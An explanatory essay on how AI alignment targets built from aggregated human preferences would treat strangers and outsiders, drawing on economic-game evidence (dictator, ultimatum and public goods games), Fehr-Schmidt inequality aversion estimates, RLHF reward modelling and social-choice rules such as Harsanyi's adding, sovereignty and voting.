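# Would an AI aimed at aggregated human preferences be kind? The evidence from economic games

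## What it means to aim an AI at human preferences, and how kindness is measured

An AI's alignment target is the goal or standard of conduct that its makers try to give it. Under several proposals, the AI should pursue what people in general want, as far as its makers can learn this from choices, votes, ratings or predictions. People have preferences about what others get as well as about what they get themselves. Economists call these social preferences, and for some forty years they and anthropologists have measured them with simple games played for real money. The results are evidence about how an AI would treat people if its makers built its goal from such preferences.

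Suppose an airline cancels a flight and owes two passengers, who are strangers, a total of $100 in credit. Whoever responds first on the airline's website decides how to split it, and that decision is final. One passenger, Ruth, has an AI agent that handles her travel and responds within a second. The other passenger is asleep. Ruth has left no instructions, so the agent can take the whole $100 for her, divide it evenly, or choose any split in between.

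### Four ways to draw a target from people

The simplest approach is to record how people split money in situations like this one and train the agent to copy them. If two passengers in three keep everything and one in three divides the money evenly, the agent will make each choice about as often as the passengers do.

The makers can also fit a model of people's preferences and have the agent maximise it. They assume that a hidden score, a utility function, lies behind people's choices, and they look for the function that best explains those choices. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual model, Boltzmann rationality. It allows for people not always picking the highest-scoring option, but makes a choice more probable the higher it scores: P(c) ∝ exp(k·U(c)), where U is the expected utility of choice c and k is how reliably people pick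 the better option. Suppose the fit shows that passengers' weight on others, meaning how much another person's gain counts in their choices relative to an equal gain of their own, is 0.3. They then value a dollar for a stranger at 30 cents of their own. Keeping the $100 scores 100, and the even split scores 50 + 0.3 × 50 = 65. With k at 0.02, the formula predicts that one passenger in three splits evenly, which matches the data. But an agent that maximises the fitted function never splits, because 100 is more than 65. The model treats the generosity of a third of the passengers as error. A richer model that let passengers differ from each other could avoid this, so the agent's behaviour depends heavily on modelling decisions that passengers never see.

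The makers can also ask people directly, by having them vote on what agents should do or rate what an agent did. An aggregation rule then turns many people's preferences into one ranking or goal, for example by summing, voting or bargaining. Voters face a different question from a passenger with the money in hand. Someone who would keep the $100 might still vote for even splits, since next time they could be the one asleep.

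Extrapolation means predicting what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer, and aiming the AI at that instead of what they want now. The best-known proposal of this kind is Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 "coherent extrapolated volition". Nobody can observe such preferences directly, so the split would depend on someone's theory of how people change their minds.

Makers could also aim an AI at a moral standard instead of preferences. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, list candidates such as acting with compassion and wisdom, or being beneficial to all sentient beings. They grant that preferences are much easier to work with, since social scientists know how to measure them and machine-learning researchers know how to extract them, but they deny that this makes preferences the right target. In their view, the right target depends largely on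 what the system can do. An assistant that can significantly affect only its owner may perhaps follow the owner's wishes, but a system that could shape the whole future of humanity should not depend on any one person's whims. For cases in between, they find it natural to aggregate the preferences of the people with a stake. Ruth's agent already affects someone other than its owner, because every dollar it wins for her comes from the other passenger.

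### How ratings shape current systems

Of the four routes, rating has played the largest part in training today's chatbots. The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. A rater sees a prompt and two responses and picks the better one. The developers use many such picks to fit a reward model, a function r that gives each response a score. The modeled probability that people prefer response y to response y′ is σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where σ is the logistic function, which converts a difference in score into a probability, so equal scores give 50%. The developers then train the chatbot to produce responses that score highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from the chatbot they started with.

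The raters are often contractors. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) reported that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of them to read real ChatGPT conversations, summarise what the user wanted, and rate and critique a set of replies. Under one of the instruction guides, a reply should "understand the user's intent, provide helpful and accurate assistance" and have a clear and suitably warm style. These criteria concern how well a reply serves the user, so a rater who applied them to Ruth's agent would have little reason to think about the sleeping passenger.

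Developers pool ratings from many people to train a single reward model. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that the usual method treats raters as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise around a single shared truth. Given unlimited comparisons and a flexible enough scoring function, the reward model ranks responses by their Borda score, which is the chance that a randomly drawn rater prefers the response to a randomly drawn alternative. A reply that hardly anyone minds can therefore beat one that a narrow majority likes best. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes that pooling many evaluators' comparisons does not recover a neutral "human preference". The single score also reflects how the developers sampled the comparisons, how they modelled the labels and which loss function they chose.

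Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, no longer relies on ratings alone. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that when the company trained Claude 4, the vast majority of its alignment data was standard chat-based RLHF. It has since added documents about Claude's constitution, a written account of the values the company wants the model to have, and example conversations in which the model advises users on ethical dilemmas. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 mentions both crowd workers who help through "preference selection" and post-training aimed at the values in the constitution. Somebody still has to choose what goes into a constitution, though, and Halpern and colleagues remark that this only moves the aggregation from answers to principles.

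### Kind and typical

A target for an AI is typical if it reproduces the trade-offs ordinary people make, and kind if it gives real weight to everyone the AI's actions affect. A target can have either property without the other.

Suppose ten farms share an AI that runs the sluice gate on their stream. The farmers care about their own fields and, rather less, about one another's, but give no thought to a village downstream. In a dry week, holding back water would add $1,000 to the farms' harvests and cost the village $3,000. An AI that reproduces the farmers' trade-offs holds the water back, so its target is typical of the farmers but unkind. An AI that gives a villager's dollar half the weight of a farmer's lets the water through, because it counts the village's loss as $1,500, which is more than the farms would gain. That target is kind but not typical, since no farmer would have made that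 choice. If the farmers had cared enough about the village, the same target could have been both typical and kind.

In this example, the farmers are the people counted, meaning the aggregation includes their preferences. The villagers are outsiders because the AI affects them but the aggregation leaves out their preferences. The AI's makers could include the villagers by asking them too. They cannot ask animals or people not yet born, and AI systems may be another group of outsiders.

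People disagree about how much kind behavior would differ in practice from what people typically want. Some expect an AI that does what people want to serve mostly selfish wishes, since households spend most of their income on themselves, their families and their friends. Others think asking everyone is still the fairest option, because anyone who gave the AI a kinder goal would be imposing their own idea of kindness on everyone else.

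Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to the assumption, which both camps tend to accept, that preferences are a good enough stand-in for values. People construct their preferences from reasons and values, they argue, and those preferences shift with context, change over a lifetime and adapt to the available options. A record of preferences leaves out the reasons behind them. It is also easy to collect the wrong kind of preference. In their hypothetical case, developers ask users whether they would enjoy a chatbot that can generate copyrighted short stories, and most say yes. Adding up those answers may be a fair guide to what would please the users, but it is a poor guide to whether the chatbot should generate the stories, given the legal and moral considerations. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) restates the critique and adds evidence from two laboratory experiments by Cettolin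 and Riedl, in which about half the participants chose in ways that do not fit standard models of rational preference.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that each AI follow norms suited to its role, such as those of a good assistant, rather than preferences. Stakeholders would negotiate and agree on these norms. Such a norm might forbid Ruth's agent to take everything from a sleeping stranger, whatever Ruth or the average traveller would prefer.

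This is a strong objection to inferring anyone's values directly from a single experimental number, but the numbers are still useful. The same paper treats the preferences that researchers elicit as information about what people care about. Negotiated norms also depend on bargaining among people, where a party with no say gets only what the others are willing to give it, and the games measure that willingness.

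### Three games

In the dictator game, one person divides a sum with another, who has no say. An experimenter gives Anna $10 and tells her she may send any part of it to Ben. She sends $3 and keeps $7, and the game ends. Ruth's agent faces the same problem with a larger sum. If Anna cared only about her own money, she would send nothing, so she must also value something else, whether Ben's gain, a sense of having been fair or relief from feeling greedy. The gift also rules out the simplest account of her motives, that she gives Ben's dollars a fixed weight relative to her own. With a weight of 0.3 she would keep all $10, and with any weight above 1 she would send it all. To send $3, she must value the dollars differently as the split changes, or care about the split itself.

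In the ultimatum game, one person proposes how to divide a sum of money, and if the other rejects the proposal, both get nothing. If Anna proposes to keep $8 and give Ben $2, and Ben refuses, he in effect pays $2 to take $8 away from her. If Ben cared only about money, he would accept any offer above zero, and if Anna knew this and also cared only about money, she would offer him the minimum. Generous offers are harder to interpret here than gifts in the dictator game, because Anna may offer $5 out of kindness or out of fear that Ben will refuse. One way to tell is to see what she gives when he cannot refuse.

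In the public goods game, each member of a group keeps money or pays it into a pot, which the experimenter multiplies and shares out equally among all members. Suppose four players start with $10 each and the experimenter doubles the pot. If all four pay in everything, the $40 becomes $80 and each leaves with $20. If Anna keeps her $10 while the other three pay in theirs, the $30 becomes $60 and everyone gets $15, so Anna leaves with $25 and the others with $15. Each dollar a player pays in costs that player 50 cents on balance and gives each of the other three 50 cents.

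At that rate, a player who always values a dollar for someone else at 50 cents will contribute everything, because each 50 cents given up brings others $1.50, which the player values at 75 cents. Given $10 in the dictator game, the same player sends nothing, because each dollar sent to Ben costs a full dollar and is still worth only 50 cents to the player. An AI developer who saw only one of these games would badly misjudge this person.

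Economists pay players real money because people can claim to be generous in a questionnaire without giving anything up. Li points to a long line of research on the gap between what people say they prefer and what they do. A player who gives away three real dollars shows how they act, at least when three dollars are at stake. Experimenters also keep players anonymous to limit selfish reasons for giving. If Anna knew Ben, or expected to meet him again, she might send money to win his goodwill or improve her own reputation. Those motives mostly disappear when neither will ever learn who the other was.

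Anonymity is a drawback for anyone who wants to build an AI's goal from the results. Outside the laboratory, people usually deal with others who know them and can hold them to account, and some of their decency may depend on that. An AI that learned from anonymous choices would learn how people behave when nobody can hold them to account. This may be the relevant evidence for Ruth's agent, since the passenger on the other side is a stranger who will probably never find out how the agent decided on its split.

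## The dictator game: how much people give a stranger

Christoph Engel's *Dictator games: a meta study* (2011), the standard meta-analysis of the dictator game, combines results from 616 treatments, or separate versions of the game, in 131 papers. On average, the dictators (the people who divide the money) gave away 28.35% of it. The most common choice was to give nothing, which 36.11% of dictators did, while 16.74% split the money equally and 5.44% gave all of it away. The other 42% or so gave some other amount.

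These results have held up fairly well. Economists who rechecked Engel's data corrected 286 standard errors and 10 averages, and most of the conclusions still held. FORRT's *Dictator games*, an entry in an online atlas of reproduced studies, lists a 2014 re-analysis by Zhang and Ortmann that found the results robust, except for how Engel coded experiments in which dictators could also take money. *Taking games* (Flage, 2024) pooled 39 experiments with 7,262 offers and found an average gift of about 27.5%.

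But results vary between experiments far more than chance would produce. Experimenters vary how anonymous the players are, how much money is at stake, whether players may take as well as give, and where they recruit. They also use different protocols, a difference few of them paid attention to until recently. In the standard protocol, half the participants decide and the other half only receive. In the interactive protocol, every participant gives to one person and receives from another, and so ends up with two payments. Some experimenters have everyone decide but carry out only a random half of the decisions.

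Across Engel's experiments, participants gave less on average under the interactive protocol, after allowing for other differences between the experiments. Their gifts also depended more on how much the experimenter multiplied each dollar given. However, one group of online participants gave more under the interactive protocol. Ruth's agent is in the standard situation, because the sleeping passenger has nothing to send back. If its makers trained it on interactive games, they would be using the choices of people who expected to receive something themselves.

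### Copying the choices

Suppose the makers use Engel's figures as their record of how people treat a stranger, and the agent then splits $100 on 1,000 occasions for passengers like Ruth.

An agent that copies the most common choice gives the 1,000 strangers nothing, even though almost two thirds of the dictators gave something. An agent that copies the average gives each stranger $28.35, or $28,350 in all. An agent that samples, making each choice as often as people made it, gives away about the same total but divides it unevenly. About 361 strangers get nothing, 167 get $50, 54 get the full $100, and the remaining 418 get other amounts.

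All three agents copy people, and the makers could defend any of them as faithful to the data. Only the sampling agent has a fully typical target, since it reproduces selfish and generous choices in the right proportions. The averaging agent is more predictable and treats every stranger alike, which many people would consider fairer, though it still keeps more than twice as much for Ruth as it gives away. How much a stranger can expect to receive therefore depends on which agent the makers choose, even though that choice looks like a technical detail.

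### A formula for guilt and envy

Copying works only where there are choices to copy. To predict what people would do in a new situation, economists fit a model of their preferences, and the best-known model for this purpose comes from Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*. They wanted to explain why people exploit their bargaining power in competitive markets but not when they bargain one to one, and why people will pay to punish free riders. Their answer was that some people care about equity. For two players, the model is:

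U = x − α·max(y − x, 0) − β·max(x − y, 0)

x is the player's own payoff and y is the other person's. The first term is the player's satisfaction with their own money. The second applies only when the other person has more, and subtracts α for every dollar of the gap, so α measures envy. The third applies only when the player has more, and subtracts β for every dollar of the gap, so β measures guilt. Fehr and Schmidt assumed that α is at least as large as β and that β is below 1. A player with β above 1 would throw away their own money just to be less far ahead.

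A passenger whose guilt is 0.29 scores 71 by keeping the whole $100, because guilt at being $100 ahead of the stranger takes 29 off the score. Giving away $10 leaves $90 and a gap of $80, for a score of 66.8. An even split scores 50. Each dollar given away narrows the gap by two dollars, because the passenger loses one and the stranger gains one. That relieves 58 cents' worth of guilt, so the passenger is 42 cents worse off for every dollar given.

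Giving makes a dictator better off only if their guilt exceeds 0.5, because each dollar given then relieves more than a dollar's worth of guilt. This holds until both players have the same amount, so someone with guilt of 0.6 gives exactly half. Giving more than half would cost money and add envy, because the giver would have less than the recipient. When a dollar given is a dollar received, the model predicts that people keep everything or split evenly, apart from those whose guilt is exactly 0.5. It doesn't explain why a dictator would send $3 out of $10, or why 5% give everything away.

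### How strong guilt and envy are

*Meta-Analysis of Inequality Aversion Estimates* (Nunnari and Pozzi, 2022) combines 85 estimates of these parameters from 26 articles. The average is 0.426 for envy and 0.290 for guilt, with a 95% probability that the true average for guilt lies between 0.212 and 0.366. This means the average person who is ahead would pay up to 41 cents to give someone else a dollar, so people put real weight on others, though much less than on themselves.

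The estimates vary widely around the averages. About a fifth of the guilt estimates are negative, which would mean that people enjoy being ahead. Envy and guilt are also essentially uncorrelated, so one can't be inferred from the other. And the estimates depend on the task. The median estimate of guilt is 0.30 when participants simply choose between payoffs for themselves and someone else, but 0.09 when they play games in which the other person's actions matter too. Nunnari and Pozzi suggest that people may be less comfortable being ahead when it is entirely their own doing. If so, an AI developer who estimated guilt from bargaining games would underestimate how much people care about someone who can do nothing for themselves.

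The revised version from December of the same year, *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates* (Nunnari and Pozzi, 2022), uses a larger set of 289 estimates from 40 articles and reports envy of 0.467 and guilt of 0.331. Average guilt is clearly below 0.5 in both versions.

### Maximising the fitted model

Suppose the makers give Ruth's agent the Fehr-Schmidt formula, with guilt at 0.29 and envy at 0.43, and have it pick the highest-scoring split. It keeps the whole $100 every time, because giving away a dollar relieves only 58 cents' worth of guilt.

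The agent gives something only if the stranger gains well over twice what Ruth loses. Suppose the airline adds a bonus to any credit that goes to the sleeping passenger, so that each dollar Ruth gives up brings the other passenger m dollars. Each dollar then narrows the gap between them by 1 + m dollars, so the agent gives when β(1 + m) is greater than 1. With β = 0.29, m must exceed (1 − β)/β = 0.71/0.29, or about 2.45.

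If the airline doubles whatever goes to the stranger, Ruth could give up $33.33 and both passengers would end up with $66.67. That outcome scores 66.67 under the formula and keeping everything scores 71, so the agent keeps everything. If the airline triples it, Ruth can give up $25 and both end up with $75. That scores 75, so the agent gives up $25 every time. The agent gives nothing until the stranger gains about $2.45 per dollar given up, then jumps straight to giving enough to make the two equal.

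The switching point is uncertain. With the revised guilt estimate of 0.331, it falls to about $2.02. Nunnari and Pozzi also tried to correct for journals' tendency to publish some results more readily than others. Their correction gave guilt of about 0.2 in the first version, which would put the switching point at $4, and about 0.4 in the revised one, which would put it at $1.50. With any of these estimates, the agent would still give nothing in an ordinary dictator game, where the recipient gets only one dollar for each dollar given.

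### Why the gifts disappear

People gave away 28% in the dictator game, but an agent that maximises a model of their preferences can give nothing, even if the model fits well.

Part of the answer is how the model treats noise, as with the passengers who valued a stranger's dollar at 30 cents. A model with guilt of 0.29 can predict many gifts by counting them as errors, but an agent that maximises the score never makes those errors. The modellers may have had no reason to think the gifts were mistakes, but they chose a model that could only count them as errors.

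Averaging across people has a similar effect. Nunnari and Pozzi recount that Fehr and Schmidt, in their original paper, assigned 30% of people a guilt of 0, another 30% a guilt of 0.25, and the remaining 40% a guilt of 0.6. In a dictator game, people split evenly if their guilt is above 0.5 and keep everything if it is below, so the 40% would give half, everyone else would give nothing, and the average gift would be 20%. But average guilt is 0.315, so an agent that maximises the formula for the average person would give nothing. Averaging guilt before deciding therefore gives a different answer from averaging people's decisions.

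The formula also assumes that guilt grows in a straight line, so the tenth dollar of a gap hurts as much as the first. If each extra dollar hurt more than the last, a moderate gift could be someone's best choice. Suppose Anna, who has $10 to divide with Ben, loses 0.2 for each dollar she is ahead plus 0.0375 times the square of the gap. Keeping everything scores 4.25, an even split scores 5, and sending $3 scores 5.6. An agent that maximised this version of her preferences would send $3, as she did. However, when Bellemare, Kröger and van Soest fitted a model with squared terms to a representative Dutch sample, they found that neither guilt nor envy curved markedly in the way this explanation requires. A curved formula might therefore fix the problem, but the makers would need evidence that it was the right one.

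### The people behind the average

In *The Many Faces of Human Sociality*, Bruhin, Fehr and Schunk (2018) looked for distinct types of people behind the average. Students in Zurich made 117 choices in each of two sessions three months apart, and the researchers analysed the 160 who attended both and chose consistently enough. Each choice was between two ways of paying the student and an anonymous partner. In one, the student could take 1,050 points and leave the partner 270, or take 690 and leave the partner 390. The second option costs the student 3 points for every point the partner gains. By varying this cost, the researchers could work out how much weight each student put on the partner's payoff. In some of the games, the partner had first done something kind or unkind.

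They then fitted a model that sorts people into groups and estimates each group's preferences at the same time, without assuming in advance that there would be, say, a selfish group. Three groups gave the cleanest sorting. The weight in the table applies when the student is ahead and works exactly like β in the Fehr-Schmidt formula. The last column shows how much the partner must gain per dollar given up before an agent that maximises that group's preferences gives anything.

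| Type | Share of students | Weight on the partner when ahead | Most they would pay to give the partner $1 | Gain per dollar needed before a maximising agent gives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly altruistic | 40% | 0.463 | 86 cents | $1.16 |
| Moderately altruistic | 47% | 0.130 | 15 cents | $6.69 |
| Behindness averse | 12% | −0.147 (not clearly different from 0) | nothing | never |

These figures come from the first session. In the second, the shares were 36%, 54% and 10%, and about three quarters of the students were classified as the same type both times. Behindness-averse students dislike having less than their partner and will pay to reduce the partner's money. Bruhin and colleagues put the amount at 78 cents for each dollar the partner loses, though their own formula gives about 30 cents.

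Bruhin and colleagues found no purely selfish type. This is compatible with Engel's finding that 36% of dictators give nothing, because each dollar given in the dictator game costs the giver a dollar. A moderately altruistic student would keep the whole sum at that price, but would still pay 15 cents to get a stranger a dollar. Earlier researchers had classed between 44% and 54% of their participants as selfish, and Bruhin and colleagues think many of these participants were probably moderate altruists who never had the chance to help cheaply. In *Social Preferences*, a review of the field, Fehr and Charness (2025) similarly conclude that a large majority of people have social preferences of some kind and that only a minority are purely self-interested.

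For someone building an AI, this makes the zeros in Engel's data less informative than they look. An agent that copied them everywhere would refuse to spend ten cents of Ruth's credit to save a stranger a dollar, even though most of the people it learned from would be willing to. An agent that maximised the moderate altruists' preferences would correctly spend the ten cents, but would still give nothing in an ordinary dictator game.

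An agent that maximised any one of the three types' preferences would keep everything there, since even the strong altruists have a weight of only 0.463. Splitting people into types therefore does not automatically bring the gifts back. Estimating each student separately would bring back some of them, because individual weights ran as high as 0.998, but Bruhin and colleagues warn that individual estimates are noisy and can be badly biased. Their sample of Zurich students is also narrow. It had no type that disliked inequality both when ahead and when behind, whereas they mention a study by Kerschbamer and Müller in which about two thirds of 3,500 people in a German internet panel did.

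The other person's earlier behaviour also matters. When a partner had first given up money to help them, the strong altruists' weight on that partner rose from 0.463 to 0.614. Because this is above 0.5, an agent maximising their preferences would split the money evenly. The sleeping passenger has had no chance to do Ruth a favour. An AI that deals mostly with strangers would usually apply the lower figure, even if its makers had measured both.

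The fitted types help predict behavior in other games, though with large gaps. The same students also played ten trust games, in which a partner could let them control a larger sum and they decided whether to share it at a cost to themselves. Personality, cognitive ability and demographic details explained 5.9% of the variation in their choices. Adding predictions based on their types raised this to 34.9%, and predictions based on individual estimates did no better. The model predicted that behindness-averse students would never share, but they often did when the cost was low or moderate, so an agent that maximised their fitted preferences would have been less trustworthy than they were.

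Maximising can sometimes make an agent more generous than people are on average. If the airline triples whatever goes to the stranger, anyone whose guilt is above 0.25 would prefer to give. In Fehr and Schmidt's original population, 30% of people would still keep everything and another 30% would be exactly indifferent. An agent that maximises for the average guilt of 0.315 would give up $25 every time, so strangers would do better with it than with a random person from that population.

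The agent would also drop some of people's worst choices. In some situations, up to 20% of the Zurich students paid to reduce their partner's payoff, and an agent that sampled from their choices would sometimes do the same. The single model that Bruhin and colleagues fitted to all the students puts a positive weight on the partner's payoff, whether the student is ahead or behind, so it treats these choices as random error. An agent that maximised that model's utility function would never pay to harm a stranger who had done nothing to it, but it would also never give a stranger anything when each dollar it gave up brought the stranger only one dollar.

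## The same people under three rules: adding up, voting and bargaining

Ruth's agent worked for one passenger. A single AI that acts for a whole population also needs a rule for combining their preferences, and that rule can matter as much as the people do. Depending on the rule, the same preferences can produce an AI that treats everyone alike or one that lets a majority take a minority's money.

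### Adding up selfish preferences

Suppose each of N people puts weight w on the average payoff of the others and the remaining 1 − w on their own payoff. Anna's utility is then:

U = (1 − w) · (Anna's payoff) + w · (average payoff of the other N − 1 people)

An AI that maximises the sum of everyone's utilities gives each person's payoff a total weight of 1. Anna's payoff has weight 1 − w in her own utility. It has weight w/(N − 1) in the utility of each of the N − 1 others, because each of them averages the payoffs of N − 1 people, including her. Her total is therefore 1 − w + w = 1, and the same calculation applies to everyone else.

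The w has dropped out, so the AI counts each person's dollar equally whether everyone is completely selfish or everyone has a w of 0.4. An AI with this target would therefore be kind to the people it counts, even if none of them are kind.

Suppose the airline doubles any credit that goes to the sleeping passenger. An agent that maximised the average person's preferences on Ruth's behalf would keep the $100 for her. An AI that added up both passengers' utilities would give the sleeping passenger everything, even if both passengers were selfish, because $200 is more than $100. Impartial treatment therefore doesn't guarantee equal shares.

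This helps to explain a claim by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that many readers find puzzling. Russell (2019), in *Human Compatible*, proposes machines whose only objective is to satisfy human preferences, which they learn about by watching what people do. He says that a suitably designed machine will not behave like the people it observes, even if they are sadistic demons. It would not pick up people's selfishness, because it uses what it learns about Anna to work out what would satisfy Anna, and it has to satisfy everyone else too. The algebra works even when w is negative, as long as everyone is equally spiteful.

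### Harsanyi's argument for adding

The usual argument for adding is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. It assumes that each person's preferences, and the AI's, satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory, so numbers can represent them and the value of a gamble is the average of its outcomes' values, weighted by probability. It also assumes that the AI is indifferent between two prospects if everyone is, and prefers one of them if everyone does. The AI's utility function must then be a weighted sum of the people's utility functions.

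Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, show why with some fruit. Ann likes apples, Bob likes strawberries, both like coconuts least, and neither cares what the other gets. Compare two coin tosses:

- Heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry. Tails gives both of them coconuts.
- Heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a coconut. Tails gives Ann a coconut and Bob a strawberry.

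Each of them has a 50% chance of getting their favourite either way, so both are indifferent, and the AI must be too. If we set the value of two coconuts at zero, half the value of pleasing both must equal half the value of pleasing Ann alone plus half the value of pleasing Bob alone. So the value of pleasing both is the sum of the values of pleasing each alone.

Someone who dislikes inequality would prefer the first toss, which always leaves Ann and Bob equal, to the second, which never does. The theorem still holds for such people. *Harsanyi's aggregation theorem without selfish preferences* (1986) proves it without assuming that people care only about themselves. The AI then adds up people's full preferences, including their guilt and envy.

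For an AI developer, the theorem is mostly a warning. The forum post *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* argues that under any rule other than adding up, the AI can make a choice that is bad for everyone.

However, the theorem shows only that weights exist, not what they should be. Harsanyi argued for equal weights, on the grounds that a person who might turn out to be anybody would choose them. The theorem also assumes that people agree about how likely things are. If they don't, according to slides by Russell (2019), the weights should shift towards the people whose predictions come true. The economist Amartya Sen objected that utility numbers based on people's choices between gambles may not measure how well off they are. If utility rises more and more slowly as well-being rises, the sum gives priority to the worse off instead of counting everyone's well-being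 equally. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018) answer that this makes Harsanyi's case incomplete but not flawed.

### When some people are more generous than others

w drops out only if everyone has the same w, but the experiments show that w differs a great deal between people. Suppose half of a large population is selfish, with w = 0, and the other half has w = 0.4.

A selfish person puts a weight of 1 on their own payoff, and the generous half adds 0.4 × ½ = 0.2, for a total of 1.2. A generous person puts only 0.6 on their own payoff and gets the same 0.2 from others, for a total of 0.8. Moving a dollar from a generous person to a selfish one therefore raises the sum by 0.4. An AI that maximised the sum would keep moving money that way for as long as it could, which would also give people a reason to appear selfish.

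Economists and philosophers call a version of this problem double counting. Mori (2026), in *Individual Sovereignty and Other-Regarding Preferences*, traces it to Paul Milgrom and Ronald Dworkin. If Alice cares about Bob's consumption, an analysis that includes her full preferences counts Bob's consumption once for Bob and again for Alice. Bob gets this extra weight because Alice is fond of him, so a person without friends doesn't get it.

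The numbers 1.2 and 0.8 also depend on a choice of scale, because they give each person one unit of weight to divide between themselves and others. The makers could instead count everyone's own dollar as 1 and add concern for others on top. A generous person would then put 1 on their own payoff and 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67, on the average payoff of the others. This describes the same choices, because only the ratio of the two weights affects what a person chooses. But everyone, selfish or generous, now has a total weight of about 1.33, so generous people no longer count for less than selfish ones.

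People's behaviour doesn't show which scale is right. One standard answer, relative utilitarianism, scores each person's worst possible outcome as 0 and their best as 1. If everyone's payoff can vary independently over the same range, this gives 1.2 and 0.8 again. If the AI is only dividing a fixed sum, the rule gives everyone equal weight. So this rule can put generous people at a disadvantage in one setting but not in another.

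### Counting only preferences about one's own life

A more drastic remedy is to ignore what people want for others. Suppose Carl has a risky hobby that is worth $100 to him and affects nobody else, and 99 neighbours who disapprove would each pay $2 to stop him. An AI that added up everyone's full preferences would weigh $198 against $100 and stop Carl.

To rule this out, Mori proposes a principle of individual sovereignty, under which society follows a person's preference when only that person's outcome is at stake. If society also satisfies the axioms of expected utility, and each person's preferences about their own life are separable from their preferences about others, then society's goal must be a weighted sum of what people want for themselves, and their concern for others can influence only the weights.

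Russell seems to rely on something like this when he defends adding. In an exchange reported in Noema's *Human-Compatible AI*, he says that an AI maximising the sum of everyone's utilities would follow Chinese values when its action affected only Chinese people and American values when it affected only Americans. That is true if neither group has preferences about how the other lives, or if the AI ignores those preferences. Otherwise, enough disapproving foreigners could outweigh the people affected, as Carl's neighbours did.

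Mori also suggests a way to set the weights. Anyone who cares about others makes trade-offs between them, so each person's preferences imply a ratio between Anna's weight and Ben's. Society's ratio is the geometric mean of all these ratios. Rescaling anyone's utility leaves their ratios unchanged, so this method doesn't need a common scale. It also nearly removes the penalty for generosity in large groups. In a population of 100 in which half have w = 0.1 and half have w = 0.4, plain adding gives a more generous person 74% of the weight of a less generous one, while Mori's rule gives them 98%. But the rule requires everyone to put some weight on everyone else, so it fails if even one person is perfectly selfish.

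The objection to this remedy is that people really do care about others. *What is the general Welfare?* (2025) quotes Fehr and Charness, who think it makes little sense to compute the best policies as if people cared only about their own consumption when the evidence shows they don't. A parent who would gladly give up a holiday to pay for a child's operation has a preference about the child, and an AI that ignores it will misjudge what the parent wants.

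It is hard to find a good compromise between respecting people's full preferences and respecting their sovereignty. Mori describes an opposite result by Eden and Piacquadio, also from 2026. They require society's goal to rise whenever any person's full utility rises, which seems mild, and find that people's concern for others then determines the goal almost entirely. A developer who respects full preferences can therefore end up largely ignoring what people want for themselves, while one who respects sovereignty ignores most of what they want for each other.

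Russell considers a more selective approach, in which the machine keeps Alice's caring about Bob's well-being but gives little or no weight to her pride and envy, as it might with sadism. Pride and envy work against caring, and he sees a practical difficulty in separating them. Suppose one Alice values a dollar for Bob at 50 cents out of caring but loses 40 cents of that to envy, while another values it at 10 cents and feels no envy. Both value it at 10 cents overall, so they make identical choices. If the AI removes envy, Bob's dollar should count for 50 cents in the first case and 10 in the second, but the AI can't tell from those choices which Alice it is serving. Russell also warns that pride and envy are so common, and perhaps so important to self-esteem, that nobody should drop them without carefully considering the effects.

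### What is left for outsiders

So far, the AI has counted the preferences of everyone affected. Now suppose there are also M outsiders, whose preferences the AI doesn't count. Each of the N people counted puts weight v on the outsiders' average payoff, leaving 1 − v for the people counted. When the AI adds up the utilities, each person counted gets a weight of 1 − v, and each outsider gets v/M from each of the N people, or Nv/M in total.

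The ten farms' AI could hold back water, which would gain them $1,000 and cost the village downstream $3,000. Suppose each farmer has a v of 0.1 and the village has 20 people. A farmer's dollar then has a weight of 0.9, and a villager's has a weight of 10 × 0.1/20 = 0.05. The AI counts the farms' gain as 900 and the village's loss as 150, so it holds the water back. If the same loss fell on only three villagers, each villager's dollar would have a weight of 0.33. The loss would count as 1,000, which is more than 900, so the AI would let the water through.

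The problem gets worse as the village grows. If 200 people lived there and each still lost $150, the total loss would be $30,000. The AI would still count it as 150, because each villager would have a tenth of the weight they had before. When people's concern for outsiders does not grow with the number of outsiders, the outsiders share a fixed amount of weight, and harming more of them does not increase the loss the AI counts.

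The result would be very different if concern did grow with the number of villagers, so that each farmer valued a dollar for any one villager at 10 cents of the farmer's own. The concern of ten farmers would then add up to a full dollar, and a villager's dollar would count as much as a selfish farmer's own, however large the village. Modest concern for each outsider is enough for equal treatment if many people hold it. The result therefore depends almost entirely on whether a measured "weight on others" applies to each person affected or to all of them together, and a game with a single recipient cannot distinguish the two.

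The remedy for double counting does the most harm here. If the AI counts only what people want for their own lives, v becomes zero and the villagers have no weight. Yet the villagers were never double counted, since the AI didn't count them even once. Its makers could ignore people's concern for others who are already counted and keep their concern for outsiders, but the outsiders would still depend on other people's goodwill.

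### Putting it to a vote

Suppose 100 people start out equal. Sixty of them propose to take $10 from each of the other 40 and split the $400, gaining $6.67 each. Will any of the 60 feel guilty enough to vote no?

For larger groups, the Fehr-Schmidt formula averages guilt and envy over the other n − 1 people. After the transfer, a winner is $16.67 ahead of each of the 40 losers and level with the other 59 winners. Guilt lowers a winner's utility by β × 40 × 16.67/99, or 6.73β. A winner votes no only if this exceeds the $6.67 gain, which requires a β above 0.99. The average estimate is about 0.3, and the most guilt-prone group in Fehr and Schmidt's own population had a β of 0.6, so the proposal passes by 60 votes to 40.

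When n people with equal amounts of money vote on whether a majority can take from the rest, the guilt needed to vote against it is (n − 1)/n, regardless of the size of the majority or the amount of money. For two people the threshold is 0.5, the same as in the dictator game. For three it is 0.67, and for a hundred it is 0.99. According to this model, the same person who would split money evenly with one stranger will vote to take money from 40 strangers.

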